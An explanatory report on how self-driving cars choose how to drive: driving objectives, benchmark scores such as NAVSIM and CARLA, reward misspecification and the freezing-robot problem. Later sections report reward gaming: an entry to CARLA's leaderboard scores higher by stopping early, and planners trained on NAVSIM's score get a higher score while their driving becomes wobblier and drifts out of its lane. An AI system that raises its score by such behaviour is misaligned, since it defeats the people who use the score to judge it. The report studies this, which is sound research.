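# Making Autonomous Vehicles Predictable to People: Driving Objectives, Human Preferences and Trust

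## What makes a self-driving car predictable, and how does it choose how to drive?

An autonomous vehicle uses software to sense the road, choose a path and speed, and control the steering, accelerator and brakes. Some of these cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, while others need a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. Many times a second, the software in both kinds weighs making progress on the trip against keeping a safety margin, riding smoothly, obeying traffic law and leaving other people room. People around the car see only whether it goes or waits, and they find it predictable if they can guess from experience which it will do.

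In right-hand traffic, a self-driving car must weigh several conditions before making an unprotected left turn, where it has a green light but no green arrow and oncoming cars have priority. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) require that the signal permits the turn, no pedestrian is in the crosswalk the car will cross, and the gap in oncoming traffic exceeds a minimum. This turn has the heaviest safety requirements of the 21 driving behaviours in their catalogue. They write the minimum gap as a symbol without giving it a value, and say it should be larger in poor visibility.

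Drivers also differ in how long a gap in traffic they will accept, and both five and eight seconds are ordinary choices. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a California study of 1,573 observations. Of the gaps that drivers accepted, 15% were 4.1 seconds or shorter, half were 6 seconds or shorter, and 80% were 8.6 seconds or shorter.

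Researchers can measure what a car gains and loses by going sooner, at least in simulation. *RADIUS* (2023) describes a planner that takes a cap on collision risk and looks for a manoeuvre that stays under it. Its developers ran it through 100 random left turns, ten times each, at five caps.

| Allowed collision risk | Turns that ended in a crash | Average time for a successful turn |
|---|---|---|
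| 1% | 0.0% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 0.1% | 8.8 s |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.2 s |
| 20% | 1.3% | 6.1 s |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.9 s |

The crash rate stays well below the cap because the planner overestimates risk. But one crash in a thousand left turns would still be intolerable on a real street, so the absolute figures matter less than how they change as the cap rises. Raising the cap from 10% to 20% saves about two seconds per turn, while raising it from 20% to 50% saves only another fifth of a second and more than triples the crashes. Someone has to choose the cap, and the traffic code does not specify one.

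### From sensors to a chosen trajectory

The traditional design splits the work into modules. The perception module first turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the scene, including the lanes, the state of the traffic signal, and a van approaching from 60 metres away. The prediction module then forecasts where each road user may be over the next few seconds. A good forecast includes several possibilities, since the van may keep its speed, slow down or turn off.

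Next the planner generates candidate trajectories, which are paths with speeds. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) represents each trajectory as a list of positions at fixed time steps. In one candidate the car waits at the line, in another it creeps forward, in a third it goes ahead of the van, and in a fourth it goes behind the van. Finally the planner scores every candidate, and the car follows the one with the best score.

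*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant of the last two steps. Its planner makes random changes to the controls in the current plan and works out where each altered plan would put the car. It gives each plan a penalty and averages the plans, with weights that fall exponentially as the penalty rises. The car carries out only the first instant of the averaged plan, then the planner repeats the process with fresh measurements. Replanning keeps the car responsive, but it can also make the car hard to predict, because a small change in the forecast for the van can switch the plan from going to waiting when the bumper is already over the line.

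Engineers like modules because each has a clear job and its failures are fairly easy to trace, but problems arise where modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that its output can omit information from the original images. For example, a pedestrian may be reduced to a box with a velocity, with no record that she is looking at her phone. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) adds that errors propagate from one module to the next.

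### End-to-end driving

In end-to-end driving, one network maps camera images, often with other inputs such as the route, to a trajectory. Engineers train the network mostly by imitation, adjusting it until its output is close to what human drivers did in recordings. The British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and Tesla has moved the same way. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that the modular approach was easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult."

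With imitation, engineers don't have to write the values down, but there is no guarantee that the network learns the right ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that two trajectories can be equally close to the human's path while one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason. A measure based only on distance rates them the same. If the network outputs only one trajectory, there is also no alternative to compare it with.

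Many newer systems therefore bring candidate trajectories and their scores back inside the network. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, built one called DrivoR, which proposes 64 trajectories from four camera views. A separate part of the network then scores each trajectory for qualities such as safety, comfort and progress. On a standard benchmark, DrivoR scored 80.1 out of 100 with a single trajectory and 90.0 with 64 to choose from.

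Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also uses a design between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but keeps explicit objects and road layout inside it. A slower vision-language model, which reasons about images in words, gives it hints in unusual situations. Waymo (2026) considers such models too slow for real-time control. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai warned that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. His warning deserves some skepticism because he is talking about competitors.

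Modular planners and purely imitative networks store their trade-offs in different places, and this is the difference that matters for predictability. An engineer can open a file in a modular planner and read how much weight is given to progress relative to comfort, whereas an imitative network learns that trade-off from the human drivers in its recordings and spreads it across millions of parameters.

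### The driving objective

The score that a driving system is built or trained to maximise is its driving objective. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum over a trajectory τ:

**score(τ) = w₁·P − w₂·R − w₃·D − w₄·V − w₅·E**

- **P**, progress, is the distance the car covers along its route in the next few seconds, as a share of what it could safely cover.
- **R**, collision risk, is the chance of hitting someone or something in that time, with severe collisions counting for more.
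- **D**, discomfort, grows with hard braking, hard cornering and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and the thing that spills coffee.
- **V**, rule violations, counts breaches such as speeding or entering on red.
- **E**, effect on others, is the braking, swerving or waiting that the car forces on other people.

The weights w₁ to w₅ set how the car trades one objective against another. For instance, the ratio of w₅ to w₁ determines how much of its own progress the car gives up to save the van driver from braking slightly. An engineer can't derive the right ratio from the formula. Shinde and colleagues know of no published framework for how such weights should change with conditions.

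Real objectives are lumpier. NAVSIM, a public benchmark, tests planners on recorded traffic, and *ReactDrive* (2026) gives its formula:

**score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12**

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Both multiply everything else, so a zero on either makes the whole score zero. Among the other three terms, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. *iPad* (2025), which describes another planner, gives the thresholds. TTC, time to collision, drops from 1 to 0 if at any point in a four-second window the car would hit something in less than one second at its current speed and heading. C, comfort, drops to 0 if jerk exceeds 8.37 metres per second cubed or the car breaks one of the other motion limits. EP is progress, measured against the distance a reference planner could safely cover.

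If there is a usable gap for the left turn, a car that crosses smoothly with time to spare gets 12/12 on this score, and one that crosses with a lurch gets 10/12. A car that sits at the line for the full four seconds gets 7/12, the same as a car that darts across with under a second to spare. Few people at the junction would consider those two equally good.

NAVSIM does not measure how the car affects other road users. The recorded traffic does not react to the car under test, so the benchmark cannot detect when a van driver would have had to brake. The newer version, as described in *Latent-WAM* (2026), adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, but still none for imposing on other people. It also does not penalise a fault that the human driver in the recording committed too, according to *PlanWAM* (2026), so that driver becomes the standard. These details matter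 more because researchers also use NAVSIM scores directly as training rewards, as Yang and colleagues report. An objective that ranks behaviours differently from the people it should serve can make a car timid or reckless.

Kirby and colleagues made DrivoR drive more cautiously by changing the weights on its scores, without retraining the network. Its safety and comfort results improved, while its progress fell.

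To an observer, a steady set of weights looks like a driving style, meaning the habitual choices of speed, following distance, accepted gaps, braking and lane changes that distinguish one safe driver from another. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) measured style in a driving simulator with features such as time headway (the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed, so 30 metres at 15 metres per second is two seconds), the distance from a junction at which braking starts, and top speed in a turn. They averaged these into one score for defensiveness. The shortest gap a driver accepts and the jerk a passenger feels are also measurable parts of style. A consistent style makes a car much more predictable to people who meet it often. If it always waits for an eight-second gap, people who see it every morning can learn to expect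 that, but a visitor to the city has not had the same practice.

### Expected, preferred and safe

Driving as people expect, driving as people would like and driving safely are three different goals. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Waymo researchers, separates beliefs about what drivers will do from beliefs about what they ought to do. Predictability depends on what people think will happen. Preference includes what they think ought to happen, as well as personal taste, such as a passenger's liking for gentle stops. Safety concerns crashes and injuries, regardless of what anyone believes.

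Drivers expect others to speed, but think they shouldn't. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite 12,000 deaths in speed-related US crashes in 2022. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit does what people endorse, but may surprise the driver behind it.

Hard braking is a case where people's preferences conflict with safety. Passengers dislike it, and an insurer that bases premiums on it teaches drivers to avoid it. But it is also a common way to avoid collisions, so a car that minimised it would please people in ordinary driving and put them at risk in an emergency.

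A self-driving car can drive safely and still not behave as people expect. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 14 standard simulated situations. At a crosswalk it never hit the pedestrian, but in 71% of cases it stood still for several seconds after the person had finished crossing, which would confuse drivers waiting behind it.

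The same tests show that a self-driving system can be hesitant and still make unsafe decisions. On unprotected left turns, Autoware approached the turn ultra-conservatively about two-thirds of the time, yet it still crashed in 2.6% of runs. Its overall crash rate in simulated traffic was roughly 1,000 times that of human drivers. Liu and colleagues caution that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so this figure can't be used to estimate the crash rate of driverless taxis.

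Expectations also depend on whether a person or a machine is driving. Michigan Public (2024) interviewed a robotaxi passenger whose car signalled left at an intersection and then did not turn. He said he does that sort of thing himself all the time but had not expected it of the car: "Because the robot should be perfect, right?" Expectations vary by region too. A lane change that counts as cutting someone off in one region is normal and necessary in another.

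### Who has to live with the choice

The passenger feels the car's jerk and delay. Nearby drivers need to know whether the car will take its turn, and pedestrians and cyclists need to know whether it is yielding to them. A police officer waving traffic past a dead signal, or a road worker with a hand-held sign, needs the car to follow their directions instead of the usual rules. Only the passenger chose to deal with the car, but it has to serve all of these people with a single set of weights on its driving objectives.

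Automated driving is either driverless or supervised by a person. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in four US states. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes, but a person must supervise and remains responsible. That person has to predict what the car will do quickly enough to take over before a mistake causes a crash. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't have to supervise and can't take over, so if the software does not move into a gap in traffic, the car and the queue behind it have to wait.

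The split also affects what a driving record can show. If a supervisor nudges the accelerator at a left turn, outside observers can't tell that the software was too cautious, and if a supervisor brakes in time, they can't tell that it was too aggressive. Liu and colleagues ran a Tesla through two of their situations on a closed track and it passed both, which is evidence about the software. A million miles of supervised driving on public roads would be evidence about the software and its supervisors together, so it cannot substitute for a record of the car driving alone.

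## How does a wrong driving objective make a car reckless or timid?

A driving objective is misspecified if it ranks behaviours wrongly. Software that maximises an objective with too small a penalty for crashes will drive recklessly. If the penalty for risk is too large compared with the penalty for delay, the software will wait at a junction where a person would go. Both mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot, since each term in the formula usually looks sensible on its own.

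In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes in the driving objectives of 19 publications on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, collects points called rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The driving objective is the total points over a whole drive.

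Knox and colleagues examined ten of the publications. Only one described its task completely, so they asked the researchers behind the others for the missing details. Then they applied eight sanity checks. Four look for outright faults: an objective that rewards habits instead of results, ranks drives differently from people, or tolerates too much risk, or a policy that has learned to exploit a loophole. The other four look for warning signs, namely missing terms, overlapping terms, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete task description.

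### When crashing beats staying parked

The simplest check compares two drives. In one, the car drives well for half the route and then crashes. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the second. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine of the ten objectives, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where this matters less.)

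The objective in the original paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how an objective can make a car reckless. It awarded one point per metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It deducted up to two points for straying into the other lane, but only 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecked the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway would collect about 501 points, while a parked car would collect none. Another objective awarded five points every tenth of a second for driving at 5 metres per second and deducted ten for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of driving made up for a crash.

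Crashing was not the best outcome under these objectives. In the CARLA example, a completed trip earned 1,003 points, about twice as many as the crash, so a policy that could drive well would score higher by finishing. The fault appears when the car can't drive well or the road is icy, so that the choice is between driving badly and not driving.

It also shows up when something blocks the road. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that a car may score higher by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it, because the penalty for lost time keeps growing while the penalty for a collision is fixed. The second objective above deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second. If the obstacle is never going to move, waiting for more than about ten seconds loses more points than driving into it.

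### How many crashes is a trip worth?

Passing the first check is not enough, because an objective can rank a crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point. Suppose a car either completes its trip, with probability p, or crashes halfway. At some value of p, driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

**G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)**

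Here G is the total score of a drive. Solving for p gives:

**p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))**

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. It also covers half a trip on the drive that ends in the crash, so:

**km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length**

If a car scores +100 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of arriving, p, is 10/110, or one arrival for every ten crashes. If crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, those eleven drives cover 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 km. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 6 km.

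If the designer wants the car to accept no more than about one crash per million kilometres, one crash has to cancel out the points from roughly 100,000 successful trips. Each trip earns 100 points, so the score for a crash has to be close to −10 million. Few people would guess that number from a formula in which arriving is worth 100. The calculation assumes that crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, that all crashes are equally bad, and that points count the same whether they come early or late. Changing these assumptions would change the answer somewhat, but −10 would still be too small a penalty.

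The two published objectives that passed the first check did badly on this one. One, for crossing intersections, including left turns, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and a little for time. This made driving worthwhile with up to one crash for about every five successful crossings, or one every 0.11 km. The other objective was stricter, making driving worthwhile with up to one crash every 1.02 km.

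For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash, using police-reported crashes and a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol. Under the stricter objective, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still be rated acceptable. None of the nine objectives required a car to drive more safely than they do.

### A penalty high enough to stop the car

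It is tempting to conclude that the crash penalty should simply be enormous. At an unprotected left turn, this can produce the opposite failure.

Suppose that waiting for the next gap costs 10 points and a crash costs 10,000, while turning safely now costs nothing. The expected cost of going is the probability of a crash times 10,000. The car should go if:

**crash probability × cost of a crash < cost of waiting**

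So the car accepts any gap with a crash risk below 10/10,000, or 0.1%. That is much too bold, because someone who made ten left turns a day at that risk would crash about every hundred days. If the designer raises the penalty for a crash to 1,000,000, the limit falls to 0.001%, and the same person would crash about once in 27 years.

Now suppose that the software that predicts other drivers' behavior never reports a risk below 0.01%, perhaps because its developers added a margin for surprises. The expected penalty for going is then always at least 100 points, against 10 for waiting, so the car waits at every gap, including ones that any driver behind it would take. The crash penalty is reasonable and the predictor's caution may be too, but together they leave the car stuck.

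This result assumes that every crash carries one fixed penalty and every wait another, that the car treats the reported risk as accurate, and that it can't choose another route. The most important assumption is that the car decides about each gap separately, as if waiting once would get it across safely, even though the next gap will carry the same reported risk. A planner that considered the whole turn, rather than only the next few seconds, would compare a penalty of 100 for going now with 110 for going after a wait, and it would go.

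If a car waits too long, a more accurate predictor or a longer view ahead would be a better remedy than a penalty for waiting that grows over time. A growing penalty would get the car moving, but it would also make the car accept worse gaps as time passed, and a driver behind it could not tell which gap it would finally take. Even with sensible penalties, errors in predicting people can make a car freeze or push in.

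### Why designers keep crash penalties low

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. A policy that is still learning crashes often, and if the penalty is large enough, it first learns not to move. Suppose such a policy crashes on one trip in ten. With the 10 km trip above and a crash score of −10, driving earns 89 points on average, so the policy keeps practising. With a crash score of −10 million, driving loses about a million points per trip on average, so the policy scores higher by staying parked.

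Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think the objective should change to suit a car that drives badly. The right crash penalty depends on what people want, not on how well the car currently drives. To avoid the problem, they suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting training with a small crash penalty and raising it step by step to its true value by the end.

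The first suggestion has become common practice. Yang and colleagues describe a two-stage approach in which a network first learns by imitating human drivers, then improves through methods such as reinforcement learning. But this doesn't fully solve the problem. Even if a policy had learned to drive well enough to crash only once in 10,000 trips, a crash score of −10 million would give it an average of about −900 points, so training would still favor parking. Such a policy should be kept off the road, but parking is unhelpful in a simulator, where practice hurts nobody. Raising the penalty gradually addresses this directly, although Knox and colleagues left it to later researchers to show that it works.

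### Paying for habits instead of results

Temporarily reducing the penalty for crashes is one example of reward shaping, which adds points to guide learning on top of the points for what people want. Reward shaping is natural to try in driving because much of the value of a trip comes at the end, and feedback that arrives only then gives the learner little information about which of its thousands of actions helped.

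Knox and colleagues were confident that at least 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping. The designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or keeping their distance from them. They penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and, in one case, having the turn signal on. These rewards and penalties encourage habits that often go with good driving in some setting, or at least with tidy driving in a simulator.

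The car collects the points whether or not the habit helps. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Points for keeping its distance from other vehicles also reward the car for not merging. A penalty for signalling rewards it for not showing others where it is about to go. In the racing game, the researchers reported that their cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

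Trade-offs also occur among things people really want, such as saving fuel and avoiding collisions. If the weights are right, using more fuel to avoid a crash makes the drive better and raises the score. If the car gives up safety to collect points for lane position, the score may also rise, but the drive is worse. Optimising the score more strongly then does more damage. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

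Some kinds of shaping avoid the problem. In the best-known method, the designer gives every situation a value and adds the change in value to the car's score at each step. A car that drives in a circle therefore gains nothing overall. If all drives end at the same value, every drive from a given starting point gets the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change how the drives rank. With a plain bonus for forward movement, a car can keep earning points by circling forever and never arrive. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping separated the extra points from the true objective or discussed a guarantee that the ranking would stay the same.

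### Missing and redundant terms

If a driving objective rewards progress but leaves out the passenger's comfort, nothing in it discourages hard acceleration and jerk. Abouelazm and colleagues found that nine of the publications they reviewed had no comfort term. Many also gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car scraped something in a car park or hit a pedestrian at speed. The most damaging omission for predictability is the car's effect on other road users, which, as already noted, NAVSIM leaves out.

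Redundant terms cause a different problem by counting the same outcome more than once. Knox and colleagues give the example of an objective with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both cover damage to the car, but only the first covers harm to people, so together they give too much weight to damage to the car. The remedy is to split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and repairs to the car, and to count repairs only once. Overlap can also make a car timid. If collision risk, distance from other cars and time to collision are each penalised, a close pass is penalised three times, and a designer who set each weight separately may not realise how large the total is.

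Even a term that everyone agrees on can be hard to define. For example, measuring progress as the share of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passenger off halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues prefer the second taxi, as would most passengers who need to arrive on time.

One proposal is to express every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit and can be added. Regulators already do this for deaths. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. There is no equally established value for making a cyclist nervous. Designers can also learn an objective from people's choices, and the same checks apply to it.

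### A score that rewarded stopping

The scoring rule caused the timid failure in a public competition, CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0. The competition tested driving software on simulated routes of around 10 km, each with about a hundred difficult situations. The score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that started at 1 and shrank with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halved the factor.

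Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that for most software the best strategy was to give up early. Let x be the share of the route completed, L its length in kilometres and I the factor by which the average kilometre of driving shrinks the score. The expected score is roughly:

**score = 100 × x × I^(xL)**

The score rises in proportion to x, the fraction of the route completed, but it is also multiplied by a penalty factor of I for every km driven. On a route of L km, the score therefore peaks at x = −1/(L × ln I). For the researchers' own software, I was about 0.43 and L was 10.295, so the car would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km, 11.5% of the way along the route. Finishing the route would give the highest score only if I were at least about 0.907.

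They put this into practice by making the car stop after 1.5 km. Its score on the validation routes rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although its driving had not improved and it now completed 11% of each route instead of 69%. People found and programmed this exploit, but training software on the same score would have rewarded the same behavior. Zimmerlin and colleagues note that no good entry on the leaderboard completed more than 18.1% of its routes, and infer that all the good entries stopped early in some way, deliberately or not.

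One proposed score multiplies route completion by a penalty based on infractions per kilometre rather than total infractions, so the score rises steadily with distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalised score for the long validation routes. The Leaderboard organisers also changed the official penalty, and Leaderboard 2.1 gives a strong incentive to finish, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

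### Benchmark scores as training rewards

Since 2021, many researchers have used benchmark scores as rewards instead of writing their own. Yang and colleagues note that such scores take little computation and are easy for others to reproduce. In *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026), the NAVSIM simulator scores a model's proposed trajectories between 0 and 1, and this score is the main reward for driving. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) uses the NAVSIM score alone as the planning reward in its first stage of training, then replaces it with rewards for safety and for ending up in the right place.

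NAVSIM's score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort, multiplied by two gates. The collision gate penalizes crashes with static objects less, only halving the score. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, took the weights of 5, 5 and 2 from an earlier rule-based planner called PDM and a 2023 competition. It reports that the top three entries in NAVSIM's own competition would have kept their places with equal weights. That is reassuring for ranking finished systems, but it is little evidence of what happens when a system trains on the score.

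NAVSIM gives a car that waits 7/12 if there was room to make progress, and a car that causes a crash 0, so it passes the 2021 test that seven of nine older objectives failed. But going smoothly scores 12/12, so going has a higher expected score than waiting as long as the chance of a crash is below the indifference point of 5/12, or about 42%. Over a hundred such scenes, a policy that always went and crashed in 41 of them would average 0.59, slightly better than the 0.583 for one that always waited. No real system drives like this, because good planners can usually tell a safe gap from a deadly one, but the score favors going when a planner can't tell.

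In other situations, the same score rewards waiting. Its progress term uses a planner called PDM as the reference. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if neither PDM nor the car under test would get more than five metres along the route, every trajectory that passes the gates receives full marks for progress. So a car that passes the gates and waits where PDM would also wait loses no progress points. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that PDM drives safely in routine traffic but is too conservative where drivers have to negotiate. A policy rewarded simply for reaching its goal was more assertive in those situations, but did worse on comfort and lane position. A hybrid of the two beat both in nearly all settings.

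*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) measures the progress term's effect more directly. Its planner was trained on parts of NAVSIM's newer score, with no human driving to imitate. The planner scored 72.0 out of 100 with only the safety terms as a reward, and 82.4 with progress added. Some of that gain is automatic, since progress is part of the score, but the paper also says that the term encourages the planner to keep up its speed within the safety limits.

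*NAVSIM* acknowledges that its original score ignores traffic lights and stop signs and doesn't penalize the car for being hit from behind. A car that brakes sharply for no reason, one of the most common complaints about timid driving, therefore loses no points for the resulting collision. The newer version adds gates for traffic lights and driving direction. *Vault* (2026) gives the full formula for this version, in which progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5 out of 16, while lane keeping and two comfort terms have 2 each. By the same arithmetic as before, going now beats waiting if the chance of a crash is below 5/16, or about 31%.

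### What training on the score does to the driving

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score through behaviour that its designers did not want. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the software is at fault for correctly maximising a bad objective. They found no blatant cases in their 2021 survey, and suspected that designers had already removed them by tuning the reward. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the car behaved well. This method removes only the failures that designers notice in the settings they check.

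Zhu and colleagues looked for subtler effects in planners that others had released. They compared versions trained by imitation with versions that were then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward was usually NAVSIM's score or something close to it. In the table below, heading jitter is how much the planned changes of direction vary in total over four seconds, so a higher number means a wobblier plan.

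| Planner | NAVSIM score | Lane-keeping score | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 to 2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

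In four of the five pairs, the score went up while lane keeping got worse and the plans became less steady. The exception, NoRD, improved on nearly everything, perhaps because it started from a much lower score and had more ordinary mistakes to fix. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may limit how strangely it can behave. Training on a benchmark score therefore doesn't always make other aspects of driving worse, but a higher score is weak evidence that they haven't worsened.

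Part of the explanation is that the original score gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that were almost identical in every scored respect, but one of each pair strayed into oncoming lanes. Those cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, and their scores differed from those of the lawful cars by about 0.00002. When the researchers made direction a gate, as the newer version of the score does, the difference grew to about 0.8. This is Knox's missing-attribute problem in a current benchmark, and adding the attribute fixed it here.

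The score includes comfort, but comfort hardly affects it, because 99.86% of the trajectories that Zhu and colleagues evaluated stayed within the comfort limits. Driving more gently than the limits require does not raise the score. One planner generated 800 candidate trajectories for each scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several tied for the highest score. The tied trajectories differed widely in how sharply they turned, which a passenger would have cared about.

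The newer version includes a comfort term that bears directly on predictability. It compares the motion from two successive plans and fails the car if they differ too much. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive model's result on this term fell from 0.76 to 0.33 in the recorded scenes, and Qwen-Drive's fell from 0.81 to 0.34. Both planners had improved at staying on the road and making progress, and their overall scores showed no reliable change. The overall scores therefore did not reveal that the cars' intended motion now changed much more from one moment to the next.

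A controller between the plan and the wheels can hide these problems by smoothing out the plan. Zhu and colleagues tested the planners in 288 hard scenes, replanning every half second. With a controller that tracked each plan, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 0.70 to 0.83. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the same training lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.40, and the car left the road in 111 scenes instead of 26. Both ReCogDrive models showed the same reversal, while NoRD improved in both tests.

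In an earlier set of runs without the smoothing controller, most of the trained Qwen-Drive's individual plans had the car slowing down. But in 196 of 287 scenes, each new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment, so the car kept going faster than planned. The version trained only by imitation did this in one scene. These runs exaggerate the danger because real cars have controllers, and Zhu and colleagues have not isolated which part of the planned motion causes this mismatch.

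## Why do cars freeze or push in among people, and can they learn to negotiate?

A car with a sound driving objective can still misbehave if it mispredicts what people will do. Suppose it has to change lanes at 10 metres per second, in front of a van doing 15, and can't speed up for the next few seconds. The van will have to slow by 5 metres per second. If its driver brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the van gets 12.5 metres closer to the car before their speeds match. If the driver brakes at 2.5, it gets only 5 metres closer.

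With a 20-metre gap, a car that predicts the van will hold its speed will stay out, because it forecasts a collision four seconds later. If the van had braked gently, there would have been 7.5 metres to spare. With a 10-metre gap, a car that predicts firm braking will move in, and a driver who would normally slow down gently has to brake harder than he likes. Both cars can have the same penalties for crashes, delay and inconvenience to others, and differ only in how much room they predict the driver will make.

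### When every path looks unsafe

The timid version of this mistake is called the freezing robot problem, a name that comes from research on robots in crowds. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

Freezing happens to planners that first forecast where each person will go, then treat those forecasts as moving obstacles and look for a path that avoids them all. The forecasts become less certain further into the future, so the obstacles grow.

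A human driver turning left would ordinarily accept a six-second gap between two oncoming vans. If an autonomous car's forecast of each van's arrival has a standard deviation of one second, and its planner is required to keep three standard deviations clear of both, the planner has no gap left to use, because it must allow for the first van arriving three seconds late and the second arriving three seconds early.

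*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) reviews two ways that researchers had tried to solve this problem with better forecasts. Some built more accurate models of how an individual moves. Others capped the forecast's uncertainty, reasoning that the planner can count on getting a new measurement soon. Both approaches help when there are few people around.

Trautman argues mathematically that neither can cure the problem in general. Imagine that the robot knows in advance exactly where every person will walk. Its best path then has a cost of:

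**lowest cost = min over r of c(r, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)**

Here r is the robot's path, h₁ to hₙ are the paths of n people, and c is the length of the robot's path plus its penalties for collisions. This formula contains no uncertainty. Even so, as more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill up the floor, and the robot's path with the lowest c gets longer or runs into someone. Putting the uncertainty back makes this worse, because each person then takes up more of the floor.

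The mistake is to treat h₁ to hₙ as fixed, whatever r is. A forecast of what people would do without the robot there can be perfect and still be wrong once the robot is there. People walking shoulder to shoulder will usually part to let someone through, but a planner that simply extends their current paths predicts no gap. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot with such a planner swerved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall. The recorded tracks show people passing between one another.

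### Expecting people to make room

A planner can include people's reactions in two ways. The dangerous way is to pick its own path and assume that everybody will adjust. Trautman rejects this because it amounts to assuming that the robot controls the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and overaggressive.

He prefers to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd. His planner first forecasts the movements of each person and the robot separately, then evaluates the paths together, giving a low probability to combinations in which any two come too close. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination. If a person doesn't give way, new measurements outweigh the initial expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

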